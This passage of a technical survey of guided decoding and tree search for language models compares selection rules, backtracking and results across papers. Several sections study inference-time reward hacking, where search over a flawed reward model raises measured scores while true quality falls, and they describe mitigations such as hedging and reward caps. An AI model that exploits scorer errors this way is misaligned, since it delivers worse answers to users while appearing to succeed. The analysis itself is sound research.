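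Longer nodes also complicate the selection rule, because a step's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token step has a probability of 0.12 and a 40-token step 0.015, which would give the longer step an eighth of the shorter step's bonus. Ding and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both. When they varied the number of tokens per node, single tokens generally worked best for controlling tone, and slightly longer chunks worked better for summaries.

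In some systems, each node is a whole solution and its children are revised versions of it. Wei and colleagues give MCTSr and LLaMA-Berry as examples. The search decides which draft to revise next. Because every draft is complete, unit tests or an answer checker can score it directly, and the program needs no value function for partial text. But the model must generate a complete solution for each new node, and the score doesn't show where the error is.

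### Averages and maximums

PPO-MCTS backs up an average, while Ding and colleagues give each node the highest return among its children. If the search has tried a1 and a2 once each, the average for A is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

The argument for using the maximum is that the program makes every choice in text generation, whereas a chess opponent can avoid a line that is good for the program. Once the search has found an excellent continuation, the program can output it, even if the alternatives are poor.

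The argument for using the average is that scores contain errors, and the maximum tends to pick a score with a large upward error. Suppose ten children all have a true value of 0.5 and the scorer's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of their scores will be close to 0.5, but the highest will be about 0.65, and this overestimate can grow as the maximum is passed up the tree.

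Wei and colleagues therefore recommend the maximum for code with reliable tests, where one passing program is enough. They recommend averages or sums for mathematics, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They suggest the minimum for tasks that combine document retrieval with reasoning, where one irrelevant document can spoil the answer.

Ding and colleagues got the highest rewards with the maximum, even though their guidance signal, a comparison of two small models, was imperfect. With Llama 3 8B, the average reward for film reviews was 4.80 with the maximum, 4.66 with a mixture of maximum and mean, and 3.29 with the mean of the children. For summaries, the average rewards were 2.18, 1.85 and 1.46, in the same order. Part of the gap may come from how the averaged versions treated finished texts, since a return of minus infinity would make any average that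 included it minus infinity.

The two rules also converge as the budget grows, because an average weighted by visits gives the most weight to the most visited children. In the small tree, the average for A starts at the expected reward of 0.5 and climbs towards the best reachable reward of 1. After 100 visits to A, only about four would have gone to a1, and the average would be about 0.96. The average for B also approaches 1, so B loses most of its lead, and in the long run the visits split about 45 to 55 between A and B. Average backup therefore measures how easily the base model succeeds from a node when the budget is small, and whether success is possible when the budget is very large.

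### When more simulations make the choice worse

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search as Feng and colleagues on GSM8K, with larger budgets. Accuracy was 56.7% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem but 53.6% at 16,000 to 18,000. Best-of-32 with the same value network reached 53.4% using about 3,500 tokens. In the trees that led to wrong answers, a few children had received most of the visits. Extra simulations widened this imbalance, and the program then chose among the children by visit count.

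Their remedy, ReSCALE, replaces the selection rule at the root with sequential halving, which shares out the simulations in rounds. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, each round gets 8 simulations:

1. Give each of the 8 candidates one simulation and drop the worse half.
2. Give each of the remaining 4 candidates two simulations and drop the worse half.
3. Give each of the last 2 candidates four simulations and keep the better one.

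No candidate can take all the simulations early, and the final choice no longer depends on which one has the most visits.

ReSCALE ranks each candidate by the sum of the logarithm of its probability, random Gumbel noise, and its value multiplied by (50 + the highest visit count). The noise makes the initial shortlist equivalent to drawing candidates at random without repeats. The multiplier makes value dominate the later rounds. If the highest count is 8, a lead of 0.1 in value outweighs a 300-fold difference in probability.

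At the same two budgets, ReSCALE scored 57.9% and 58.4%. The larger budget meant wider and deeper trees as well as more simulations. But ReSCALE used the same value network and did not decline, which suggests that the selection rule was the main cause. In a separate test, returning to the old rule at the root lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

### Settings that trade variety, fluency and score

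Two temperatures control variety in PPO-MCTS. The first, τ_d, applies to the visit counts when the program picks a token. In the small tree, raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of picking B after four simulations from 75% to 63%. The second, τ_e, applies to the base model's probabilities when the search expands a node. Setting it to 2 changes 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45, so less likely tokens get a larger bonus than they would at 1.

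Liu and colleagues tested these settings on prompts that the model had to continue in a positive tone. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. They measured variety as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| S and k | τ_d | τ_e | Positive tone | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 67.3% | 2.32 | 0.59 |
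| 10 | 2 | 1 | 62.6% | 2.45 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 84.2% | 2.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 79.0% | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 82.9% | 3.08 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 86.7% | 3.42 | 0.79 |

Raising τ_d increases variety but slightly worsens tone and fluency. Raising τ_e improves tone substantially, because the search examines tokens it would otherwise have ignored, but it reduces fluency more than raising τ_d does. Increasing S and k also improves tone and variety but reduces fluency. Liu and colleagues always raised S and k together, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more simulations from that of more candidate tokens.

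Despite the loss of fluency, even the text in the last row is slightly more predictable and less varied than ordinary top-p samples from the same model, which had a perplexity of 3.57 and a variety of 0.82. Low perplexity is not always desirable, since the most predictable text in the table is also the most repetitive.

The exploration constant c has no universal best value. Ding and colleagues got their best and most stable results between 1 and 2, and Wei and colleagues give a typical range of 1 to 4 for mathematics. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, c would have to be ten times as large for the search to make the same choices. If c is too small, the search settles on the first promising branch, and if it is too large, the search runs simulations on tokens that have already done badly.

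Ding and colleagues also vary the bonus from node to node. They multiply it by 1 + wH, where w is a constant and H is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty. In the small tree, H is 0.69 after A, where the next two tokens are equally likely, and 0.33 after B. With w at 1, the bonus for A grows by 69% and the bonus for B by 33%, so the search runs more of its simulations where the base model is least certain.

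## What happens when the guidance is wrong

Every search method described so far depends on scores that contain errors. Small errors in the scores of partial texts can build up over a long text until the output is far from the intended distribution. A reward model can also overrate certain finished texts, and a search that examines enough candidates will find them.

### A 5% bias over 400 tokens

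Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter alphabet to show how small errors build up. The base model generates a, b or c with equal probability at every step, and a finished text gets a reward of 1 if it contains no c. The target is the base model conditioned on success, which generates a and b equally often. For a text with no c so far and k letters to come, the true chance of success is (2/3)^k.

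Suppose the scorer is exact except when the latest letter is *a*, where its score is too high by a fraction ε. Token reweighting still never produces *c*, because any text containing *c* has a score of 0. But it produces *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 0.5. For an error of 5%, this is 1.05/2.05, or about 0.512.

The bias hardly matters over one letter. Over 400 letters, it raises the average number of a's from 200 to 204.9, which is about half the standard deviation of 10 in a correct sample. A text with more than 202 a's should come up 40% of the time, but with the bias it comes up 59% of the time. That gap of 19 percentage points is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. The distance is about 1 point for a single letter and 37 points for 1,600 letters. The shift in the average grows in proportion to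 the length H, while the random variation grows only with √H, so the distance grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

Every text in this example still earns the reward, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the outputs are less varied and further from the base model. With an error of 50%, the program writes "a" 60% of the time, and a text with 200 a's and 200 b's comes up about 3,500 times less often than it should.

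The errors build up because the scores break the Bellman identity, which requires each node's score to equal the weighted average of its children's scores. In this example, that average is always 2.5% too high, while the node's own score is 5% too high after a and exact after b. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores satisfy the identity, the error in the output does not grow with length, because the scores are then exact values for a slightly different reward. Scores that compare a tuned model with the base model satisfy the identity automatically, but training a network by regression on sampled outcomes does not ensure that its scores will.

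### A score that arrives one step late

In another example, the base model generates each token as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The guidance strength equals the number of tokens, so each token in the target distribution is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The scorer gives each partial text the value of the same text without its last token.

These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but they don't help choose the next token. Its two candidates always get the same score, so reweighting leaves the probability of each at one half. The average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73. Each score comes one token late, showing whether the previous token was good, so a program that only moves forward cannot use it.

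Training can produce delays like this. Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks to score strings made of four-bit or five-bit blocks. The last bit of each block is 0 if the earlier bits contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. A string succeeds only if every block ends in 0, so each block's outcome is fixed once its next-to-last bit is chosen. But the networks learned to read the last bit well before they learned to tell odd counts from even ones. At that stage of training, token reweighting can do no better than chance when choosing the next-to-last bit. With ten blocks, it would choose correctly every time in about one attempt in 1,000.

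### A random walk that can step back

To remedy errors in the guidance, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking) lets the program delete its latest token. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial texts. In the rule below, V̂ is the learned score.

1. Start at the prompt.
2. With probability 1/2, stay at the current node s.
3. Otherwise, move to a neighbouring node at random. The step back to the parent has weight V̂(s), and the step forward to the child st has weight π₀(t | s) × V̂(st). The probability of each move is its weight divided by the total.
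4. After a fixed number of steps, return the current text if it is finished. If not, run the walk again.

The root has no parent and a leaf has no children, so those moves have a weight of zero. Without the pauses in step 2, the walk would alternate between odd and even depths and never settle into a stable distribution. The forward weights are the same as in token reweighting, so the step back is the only real change.

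In the example with the late score, stepping back lets the walk use the delayed information. When the walk moves from a node in the middle of a text, it steps back 65% of the time if the latest token is 0 and 41% of the time if it is 1, so over many moves it removes more 0s than 1s.

If the final rewards are exact, the finished texts end up in the right proportions even when the scores inside the tree are wrong. Multiplying all the weights at s by π₀(s), the base probability of the partial text, leaves the move probabilities unchanged. The step forward from s to st then has weight π₀(st) × V̂(st), and so does the step back. When every branch has the same weight in both directions, a random walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A leaf y has only one branch, with weight π₀(y) × V̂(y). If V̂(y) is exp(r(y)/β), this weight is exactly the target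 before rescaling, and it doesn't depend on the scores inside the tree.

Suppose the scorer for the small tree swaps the two chances of success, giving 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B, while the final rewards are exact. Token reweighting with the swapped scores produces A-a2 73% of the time and B-b1 27%. VGB reaches the correct rates of 45% and 55% if it runs long enough.

### What the walk costs

When the scores are exact, the forward weights at any node add up to the weight of the step back, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. Ignoring pauses, it takes H² moves on average to finish its first text, where H is the text's length in tokens. For 400 tokens, that is 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for token reweighting.

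Waiting for the correct distribution takes longer. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and they bound the length of a run by H² × (1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A run ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the program may need about H runs, or roughly H³ steps in total. Longer pauses at the finished texts would reduce the total to about H². Treating each block as a single move also reduces it, since a text of ten blocks then has an H of 10, but each move requires candidate blocks from the base model.

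In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished text. This saves computation but gives up the guarantee. In the small tree with swapped scores, the first finished text is A-a2 60% of the time, about halfway between its frequency under token reweighting and the correct frequency.

The assumption about the scores is also hard to meet, because a trained network may be badly wrong on some texts. The paper proves a weaker result for scores that are accurate on average over texts from the target. The bound on the run length grows as H⁵, and the output gives most of the target's texts a reasonable probability without matching the target exactly. But training usually controls the error on texts from the base model, which is not enough. In one 40-token counterexample, the average error on the base model's texts is about one in a million, yet the scores contain no information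 about a text that makes up half of the target.

### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

The most detailed test used strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings in which 80% of the brackets were square. They then gave it a prompt of 16 round brackets, unlike the strings common in its training data. The scorer learned from 10,000 of the model's completions, and no method could check the finished strings.

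| Method | Steps per string | Balanced | Distinct balanced strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 one-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 16 one-token blocks | 272 | 96.4% | 3 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was much more accurate than token reweighting, but it took 23 times as many steps. Four settings of block selection were even more accurate, but they produced only between 2 and 18 distinct strings. Block selection is therefore the better choice for generating one balanced string, while VGB is better for generating many different ones. Adding momentum to VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Here, that version was more accurate than plain VGB and used less computation, but its output was slightly less varied.

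In another test, on 12 unusual openings, the methods could check the finished strings. The researchers measured error by comparing the positions of opening brackets with those in correct samples. VGB had a lower error than token reweighting for all 12 openings, but its momentum version lost this advantage. Rejecting unbalanced strings and starting again gives exactly the right distribution, but took about 600 steps per success, averaged over the openings, compared with about 420 for VGB. VGB used only modestly fewer steps because the base model succeeded in 1% to 10% of its attempts.

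The results for Python were mixed. A language model with half a billion parameters wrote one-line tests for a function that appends an item to a list, and both methods could check whether a test was valid. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for token reweighting. Token reweighting came closer on the types of object in the lists, but by less than the margin of error. The share of distinct tests was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for token reweighting.

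VGB's advantage also depended on the scorer's input. When the researchers measured how many Python tests were valid without the final check, VGB did better if the scorer used an average of the base model's internal states over all the tokens written so far. The advantage disappeared if the scorer used only the state at the latest token. A score that mostly reflects recent text does little to reveal an earlier mistake.

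Backtracking can help even without a trained scorer. In one task, the same small model had to write a 32-token text without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter. This enforces the rule but can make the model write strange text, such as a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". VGB used a score that was zero for any text with an "e" and otherwise rose by a constant factor with each token. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's texts more coherent across a wide range of settings.

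### When the search finds the scorer's mistakes

VGB's guarantee requires exact final rewards. Unit tests may come close to providing them, but for helpfulness or tone the final reward is usually another learned score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection by such a score to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

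In the small tree, one overrated text is enough to cause the winner's curse. Suppose the reward model gives B-b2 a score of 2, although its true reward is 0, and scores the other three texts correctly. The base model writes B-b2 only 4% of the time. Best-of-N returns B-b2 whenever it appears among the N samples, and otherwise returns a good text if the samples include one.

| Samples, N | Average score | True success rate |
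|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 86% |
| 16 | 1.48 | 52% |
| 64 | 1.93 | 7% |

The average score rises throughout, but the true success rate peaks at three samples and then falls below the base model's. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as this pattern, in which more optimisation past some threshold keeps raising the measured reward and the divergence from the base model but lowers the average true reward.

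The paper's main theorem describes the shape of this curve. Let u be the percentile of a text's score among the base model's outputs, and let p_θ(u) be the density of u when the method runs at setting θ. For best-of-N, θ is N and the density is N u^(N−1). The theorem requires that a higher setting always favours higher percentiles, and that the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ increases with u. Under these conditions, the theorem states that as θ increases, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper calls this result the inevitability of reward hacking, although only the rise followed by a fall is reward hacking.

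Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose that the worst 30% of texts by score fail, the next 66% succeed, the next 3.9% fail and the top 0.1% succeed. Best-of-N then succeeds 86% of the time with 3 samples, 11% with 100 and 99% with 5,000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion holds if the average true reward turns at most once as the score rises. That condition is plausible for many reward models but needs checking.

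### Hedging

If the curve has a single peak, a program can locate it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and propose an algorithm named HedgeTune:

1. Collect a set of responses with both their measured scores and their true rewards.
2. Convert the measured scores to percentiles.
3. Find the setting at which the average true reward stops rising, by a standard root-finding method.

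For best-of-N, the third step solves

∫₀¹ r_true(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

where r_true(u) is the average true reward of texts at percentile u. In the small tree with the overrated text, the solution is N = 2.9, which rounds to 3.

The same idea applies to soft best-of-N, which draws N samples and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, the output is an ordinary sample from the base model, and when λ is very large, the method becomes best-of-N. At the best λ, the score and the true reward have zero covariance across the returned texts. Above that λ, returned texts with higher scores tend to have lower true reward.

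Best-of-Poisson is a new method with one setting to tune, instead of the two in soft best-of-N. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. If the scores are converted to percentiles, the resulting distribution is very close to the ideal reweighted one. For the same average score, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal distribution.

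To test hedging, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the scores so that the ranking was wrong only among the top few percent. With errors in the top 5%, soft best-of-N at the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Hedging avoided the decline in true reward in the runs where hacking appeared. Where the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the small model.

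The main drawback is that this method needs true rewards. A developer can obtain them once from people or an expensive judge, but the resulting setting suits the average prompt in the sample and may be wrong for an unusual one. Root-finding may also stop at the wrong turn if the curve has more than one.

Khalaf and colleagues tuned methods that choose among complete texts. A tree search applies the scorer many times within each text, so it may pass the peak with far fewer candidates per round than the N that is safe when choosing among complete texts.

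### Higher scores and worse answers in 2026

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a strong public reward model. As they raised N from 2 to 48, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. Some high-scoring answers contained coherent but faulty reasoning.

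In Lin and Zhang's own method, when the base model is uncertain about the next token, the program uses the gradient of the reward to choose a token to insert, lets the base model continue, and keeps the best of a few continuations. As they raised the number of attempts per segment from 1 to 8, accuracy rose steadily and the reward levelled off. They attribute this to a narrower search that rarely reaches the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. But eight is a small number of attempts, and the method might show the same decline with more.

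For chatbot replies, the evidence comes from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026). They used ARGS to guide the open model Qwen3-8B. At each step, ARGS takes the most probable next tokens and applies the reward model to each one as if the text ended there. It multiplies each reward by the guidance strength, adds the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. GPT-4 compared the guided replies to 300 prompts with unguided replies from Qwen3-8B.

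At a guidance strength of 0.5, there was no sign of reward hacking. As the strength rose to 2, the average reward went up, but the share of guided replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%, meaning it rated more than 60% as worse. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, but it is a different model from the one that guided the search.

Reward models also often differ in which reply they rank highest. Wang, Lin and colleagues used three public reward models to rank ten replies to each of 300 prompts. One model's top reply matched the second model's for 36% of the prompts and the third's for only 20%, compared with 10% expected by chance. A search guided strongly by one model therefore often leads to a reply that another model would not rank first.

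### Capping the reward

A reward cap replaces every reward above a limit B with B. Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the ARGS experiment with caps of 5 and 2 on the reward for each token. Both caps lowered the average measured reward, but both did better than uncapped guidance in GPT-4's comparisons at the higher guidance strengths. With a cap of 2, there was no reward hacking at any strength they tried.

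A cap on rewards limits how far guidance can override the base model. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, guidance multiplies the probability of one text relative to another by at most exp(B/β). Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the divergence from the base model is then limited in proportion to B/β. In ARGS at a strength of 2, a cap of 2 lets a token overtake the most probable one only if its own probability is at least 1/55 as large. With a cap of 5, the limit is about 1/22,000, which excludes very little. Both figures assume that no reward is below zero, which a cap alone does not ensure because it leaves negative rewards unchanged.

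A drawback of capping is that it treats all texts above the limit as equally good. In tests on questions from Reddit, capping barely raised the average reward with ARGS, from 3.26 to 3.29. With the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues, capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the 2.95 without guidance.

Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore ask which reward between 0 and B would lead the guided model to the highest average of the original reward. They prove that the answer is a threshold. Texts above it get B and texts below it get 0, and the threshold for each prompt equals the average original reward that the guided model then achieves. In practice they use a smooth version,

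r_new = B × σ(α × (r − m))

where m is the estimated threshold and α sets how sharp the transition is. This raised the average reward to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with the prefix scorer, and GPT-4 rated the replies as better than or equal to those from the original rewards in 59% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and prompts.

The smooth threshold was also robust to random noise. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards that guided ARGS, the average reward, measured without the noise, fell from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting and stayed at 3.40 in another. But a reward model's own errors are consistent rather than random, and a threshold gives an overrated text the full reward B if its score is high enough. The cap limits how often the system writes that text but does not correct its score.

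### Why backtracking and better rewards solve different problems

VGB does not correct a wrong final reward either. Suppose the walk runs indefinitely in the small tree where the reward model gives B-b2 a score of 2. At strength 1, the finished texts have an average true reward of 0.75, up from 0.66 without guidance. At strength 2 the average is back to 0.66, and at strength 4 it is 0.23, because the system writes B-b2 77% of the time. More steps only bring the output closer to these proportions, which are correct for the flawed reward. In the bracket test without a final check, VGB took almost 400 steps per string, and 7% of its strings were still unbalanced.

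An exact final reward would have removed those strings, but it cannot make up for poor midway scores with a reasonable amount of computation. Suppose the small tree has exact final rewards and an exact score for A, but the scorer gives B 0.001 instead of 0.9. A beam search that keeps one opening drops B and never evaluates B-b1. VGB would eventually return B-b1 55% of the time, which is the correct rate, but its walk moves from the root to B only about once in 750 tries. If it stops at the first finished text, it returns B-b1 0.3% of the time. The theoretical bound on the run length also grows quickly with such errors. Its factor of (1 + ε)⁴ is 1.2 for scores within 5% of the truth, 16 for scores within a factor of 2, and 10,000 for scores within a factor of 10.

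## What guided search adds to control and alignment

Guided search can change a language model's output a great deal when the goal is a simple property such as a positive tone. It adds much less to the replies of a chatbot already trained on human preferences. The measured gain also depends on how the output is judged, because text that the search's own scorer rates highly may not seem better to a reader.

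### Steering tone and toxicity

PPO-MCTS, the tree search that reuses the value network from PPO training, produced a large early gain. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, to write in a chosen tone, then compared ways of decoding it. Every prompt had the opposite tone, so the model had to turn a negative opening positive, or the reverse, within 20 tokens. The same public sentiment classifier supplied the PPO reward and was also used to score the results.

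| Decoding method | Positive tone | Perplexity | Negative tone | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 | 65.3% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, ranked by the value network | 51.5% | 3.56 | 65.6% | 3.57 |
| Value network without a tree | 62.5% | 4.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary sampling after 500 PPO steps instead of 100 | 75.5% | 3.87 | 83.6% | 3.37 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 | 91.1% | 3.44 |

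Crowdworkers compared PPO-MCTS with ordinary sampling on 400 pairs of continuations. They preferred the tone of the PPO-MCTS text by 49% to 27% when the target was positive and by 47% to 29% when it was negative. But they found ordinary samples more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative text. For negative text they also found ordinary samples more fluent, by 44% to 34%. Liu and colleagues write that the search maintains fluency and relevance, but these figures only partly support that claim.

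In a second task, the model had to continue prompts without toxic language. Scores from Perspective API, an online service that rates toxicity, served as both the reward and the measure of the output. Liu and colleagues took the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.188 with ordinary sampling, 0.178 with best-of-20 and 0.124 with PPO-MCTS. Crowdworkers judged the PPO-MCTS text less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the ordinary text less toxic in 19%, with no preference in the rest. The search did not reduce relevance in this task, as the PPO-MCTS text was judged more relevant in 45% of comparisons and the ordinary text in 37%.

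### Which part of PPO-MCTS produced the gain

The best-of-50 result is suspiciously poor. If only one sample in ten had the right tone, 50 samples would include at least one success 99.5% of the time, and a good ranker would pick it. The value network was evidently bad at ranking finished text, and Liu and colleagues note that PPO does not train it to match the final reward. They used the sentiment classifier to guide the tree search in another test (with 81.0% success), so they could also have used it to rank the 50 samples, which would have been a much stronger baseline. Because they didn't, the table doesn't show that tree search beats best-of-N when both use the best available scorer.

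The version without a tree scored the ten most probable next tokens with the value network and drew one according to those scores. It therefore removed both the tree and the base model's influence on the choice among those ten tokens. The fairest comparison is with PPO-MCTS at ten simulations and ten candidates per token, which succeeded 67% to 84% of the time, depending on the exploration temperature. PPO-MCTS text was also much more predictable, with a perplexity below 2.7 at those settings.

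Longer training closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary sampling and PPO-MCTS for positive tone, so the search was partly making up for a short training run.

### Small gains for a trained chatbot

The chatbot was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Liu and colleagues had trained with PPO on comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. PPO-MCTS raised its average reward, as scored by the reward model used in training, from 1.718 to 1.753, while guidance without a tree lowered it to 0.895. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.035 between two replies corresponds to a preference of about 51 to 49. Human judges gave PPO-MCTS a win rate 5 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of comparisons for this task, though they give it for tone and toxicity.

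The gain from PPO-MCTS was also small in a task with known answers, in which one model wrote a relevant fact before a second model answered a common-sense question. Average accuracy over five question sets was 55.1% with no added fact, 58.7% with facts from ordinary sampling and 59.1% with facts from PPO-MCTS.

### Choosing blocks or complete replies

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models and used the smallest, PaLM 2-XXS, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the reply. A program can count tokens exactly, so the results didn't depend on a judge that might score replies too generously. Choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and divergence as choosing among 50 complete replies.

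The bounds on divergence help explain how choosing among 6 candidates for each block can match choosing among 50 full replies. The bound is 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats for one choice among six blocks, so three such choices have a total bound of 2.88 nats. At the same divergence, block selection also gave longer replies than models trained with PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

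The results were weaker when the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness. PaLM 2-L, a larger model, judged each guided reply against one from the base model. Reweighting single tokens helped little. Block selection helped substantially and did much better than PPO and IPO (a training method related to DPO), but it did not match best-of-N on complete replies at the same estimated divergence. For summaries of Reddit posts, block selection again did better than IPO but worse than best-of-N.

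Much of the shortfall against best-of-N probably comes from the scorers for partial text, which predict people's preferences less well than the reward model that best-of-N used. The loose bound on block selection's drift may also contribute.

Mudgal and colleagues also guided a model that already had DPO training. With 8 candidates per block, the DPO model did at least as well as the original model with 32, at a total divergence of about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from the search. But when the DPO model had only 4 candidates, choosing among blocks and choosing among complete replies worked equally well.

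### Combining aims and changing the base model

Guidance towards helpful and harmless replies also made them longer. Mudgal and colleagues added a second score to penalise length, and the program ranked blocks by a weighted sum of the two. Replies returned to about their usual length, but their win rate fell. Longer replies may have been more helpful, or PaLM 2-L may just have favoured length, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

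The experiment shows that a developer can change the balance between two aims by changing one number. With PPO or DPO, each new balance would need another training run.

A scorer trained for one model can also guide another. Mudgal and colleagues used scorers they had trained for PaLM 2-XXS to guide PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both performed about as well as best-of-N. All three base models belong to one family, so this is weaker evidence that scorers transfer between models from different developers.

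### Searching over rewritten instructions

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Darwin*, vary the prompt as well as the reply. Their system, DARWIN, works in rounds:

1. Ask the language model to rewrite the user's instruction in five ways.
2. Start one reply to each version and write 40 tokens of each.
3. Score the five partial replies with a reward model, always against the original instruction.
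4. Keep the best three and replace the other two with copies of those three, picked at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, without rewriting the instruction again, until the replies end.
6. Save the rewritten instructions that led most often to high scores, and begin the next round from one of them.

A copied text continues under the instruction of the reply it replaced, so a finished reply can combine the influence of several versions.

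The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 compares each reply with a stored answer that GPT-4 also wrote. The benchmark gives a plain win rate and one adjusted for length, because judges of this kind tend to favour long replies. These are the results for the chat-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Win rate | Adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
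| No guidance | 25.3% | 26.0% | not given |
| ARGS, token by token | 20.4% | 22.5% | 1,789 |
| Best of 15 | 30.7% | 29.9% | 2,023 |
| 15 samples with replacement, no rewriting | 27.2% | 32.6% | 1,715 |
| Three rounds of rewriting, no replacement | 32.4% | 26.7% | 2,472 |
| DARWIN, three rounds | 33.9% | 30.5% | 2,211 |
| DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,837 |

The two parts of DARWIN have opposite effects on reply length. Rewriting the instruction makes replies longer, which raises the plain win rate but not the adjusted one. Replacing weak partial replies, which is the actual tree search, makes replies shorter and gives the highest adjusted win rate of the decoding methods in the table.

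DARWIN beats best-of-15 by 3.2 points on the plain win rate but only 0.6 on the adjusted one. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 30% is about 1.6 points. The two methods were compared at the same number of replies, but DARWIN took 85.1 seconds and best-of-15 took 18.5. On MT-Bench, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-15 scored higher with Llama 3 (8.67 against 8.40) and DARWIN scored higher with Mistral 7B (8.24 against 7.91).

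DARWIN helped more when the model had already been trained with DPO. The raw win rate rose from 36.4% without search to 42.0% with best-of-15 and 49.1% with three rounds of DARWIN. Hung and colleagues do not report the length-adjusted rate for this test, so longer replies may explain some of the rise.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of search. Hung and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 2-billion-parameter one. The adjusted win rate for best-of-5, which ranks finished replies, fell only from 26.6% to 25.6%, but the rate for one round of DARWIN fell from 27.0% to 21.2%, well below the rate with no guidance. The researchers suggest that a weak reward model gives noisy scores to unfinished replies.

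DARWIN also spends the same effort on every part of a reply. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes this as a limitation shared by ARGS, DARWIN and similar methods, and proposes a beam search whose width changes from block to block. Hung and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the early blocks deserve more effort, because the instruction that eventually won a round was most likely to be among the leaders at the first replacement, and less likely later.

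### A small model guiding a large one

W2S-AlignTree uses MCTS to guide a large model by the difference between two small ones, one with preference training and one without. For film reviews and summaries, Ding and colleagues used 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 as the guide. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. Best-of-16, beam search and W2S-AlignTree used the same guide.

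| Method | Positive film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model on its own | 4.09 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, no guidance | 2.25 | 1.57 |
| Best of 16 | 3.98 | 1.43 |
| Beam search over five-token blocks | 4.53 | 1.89 |
| W2S-AlignTree | 4.78 | 2.19 |

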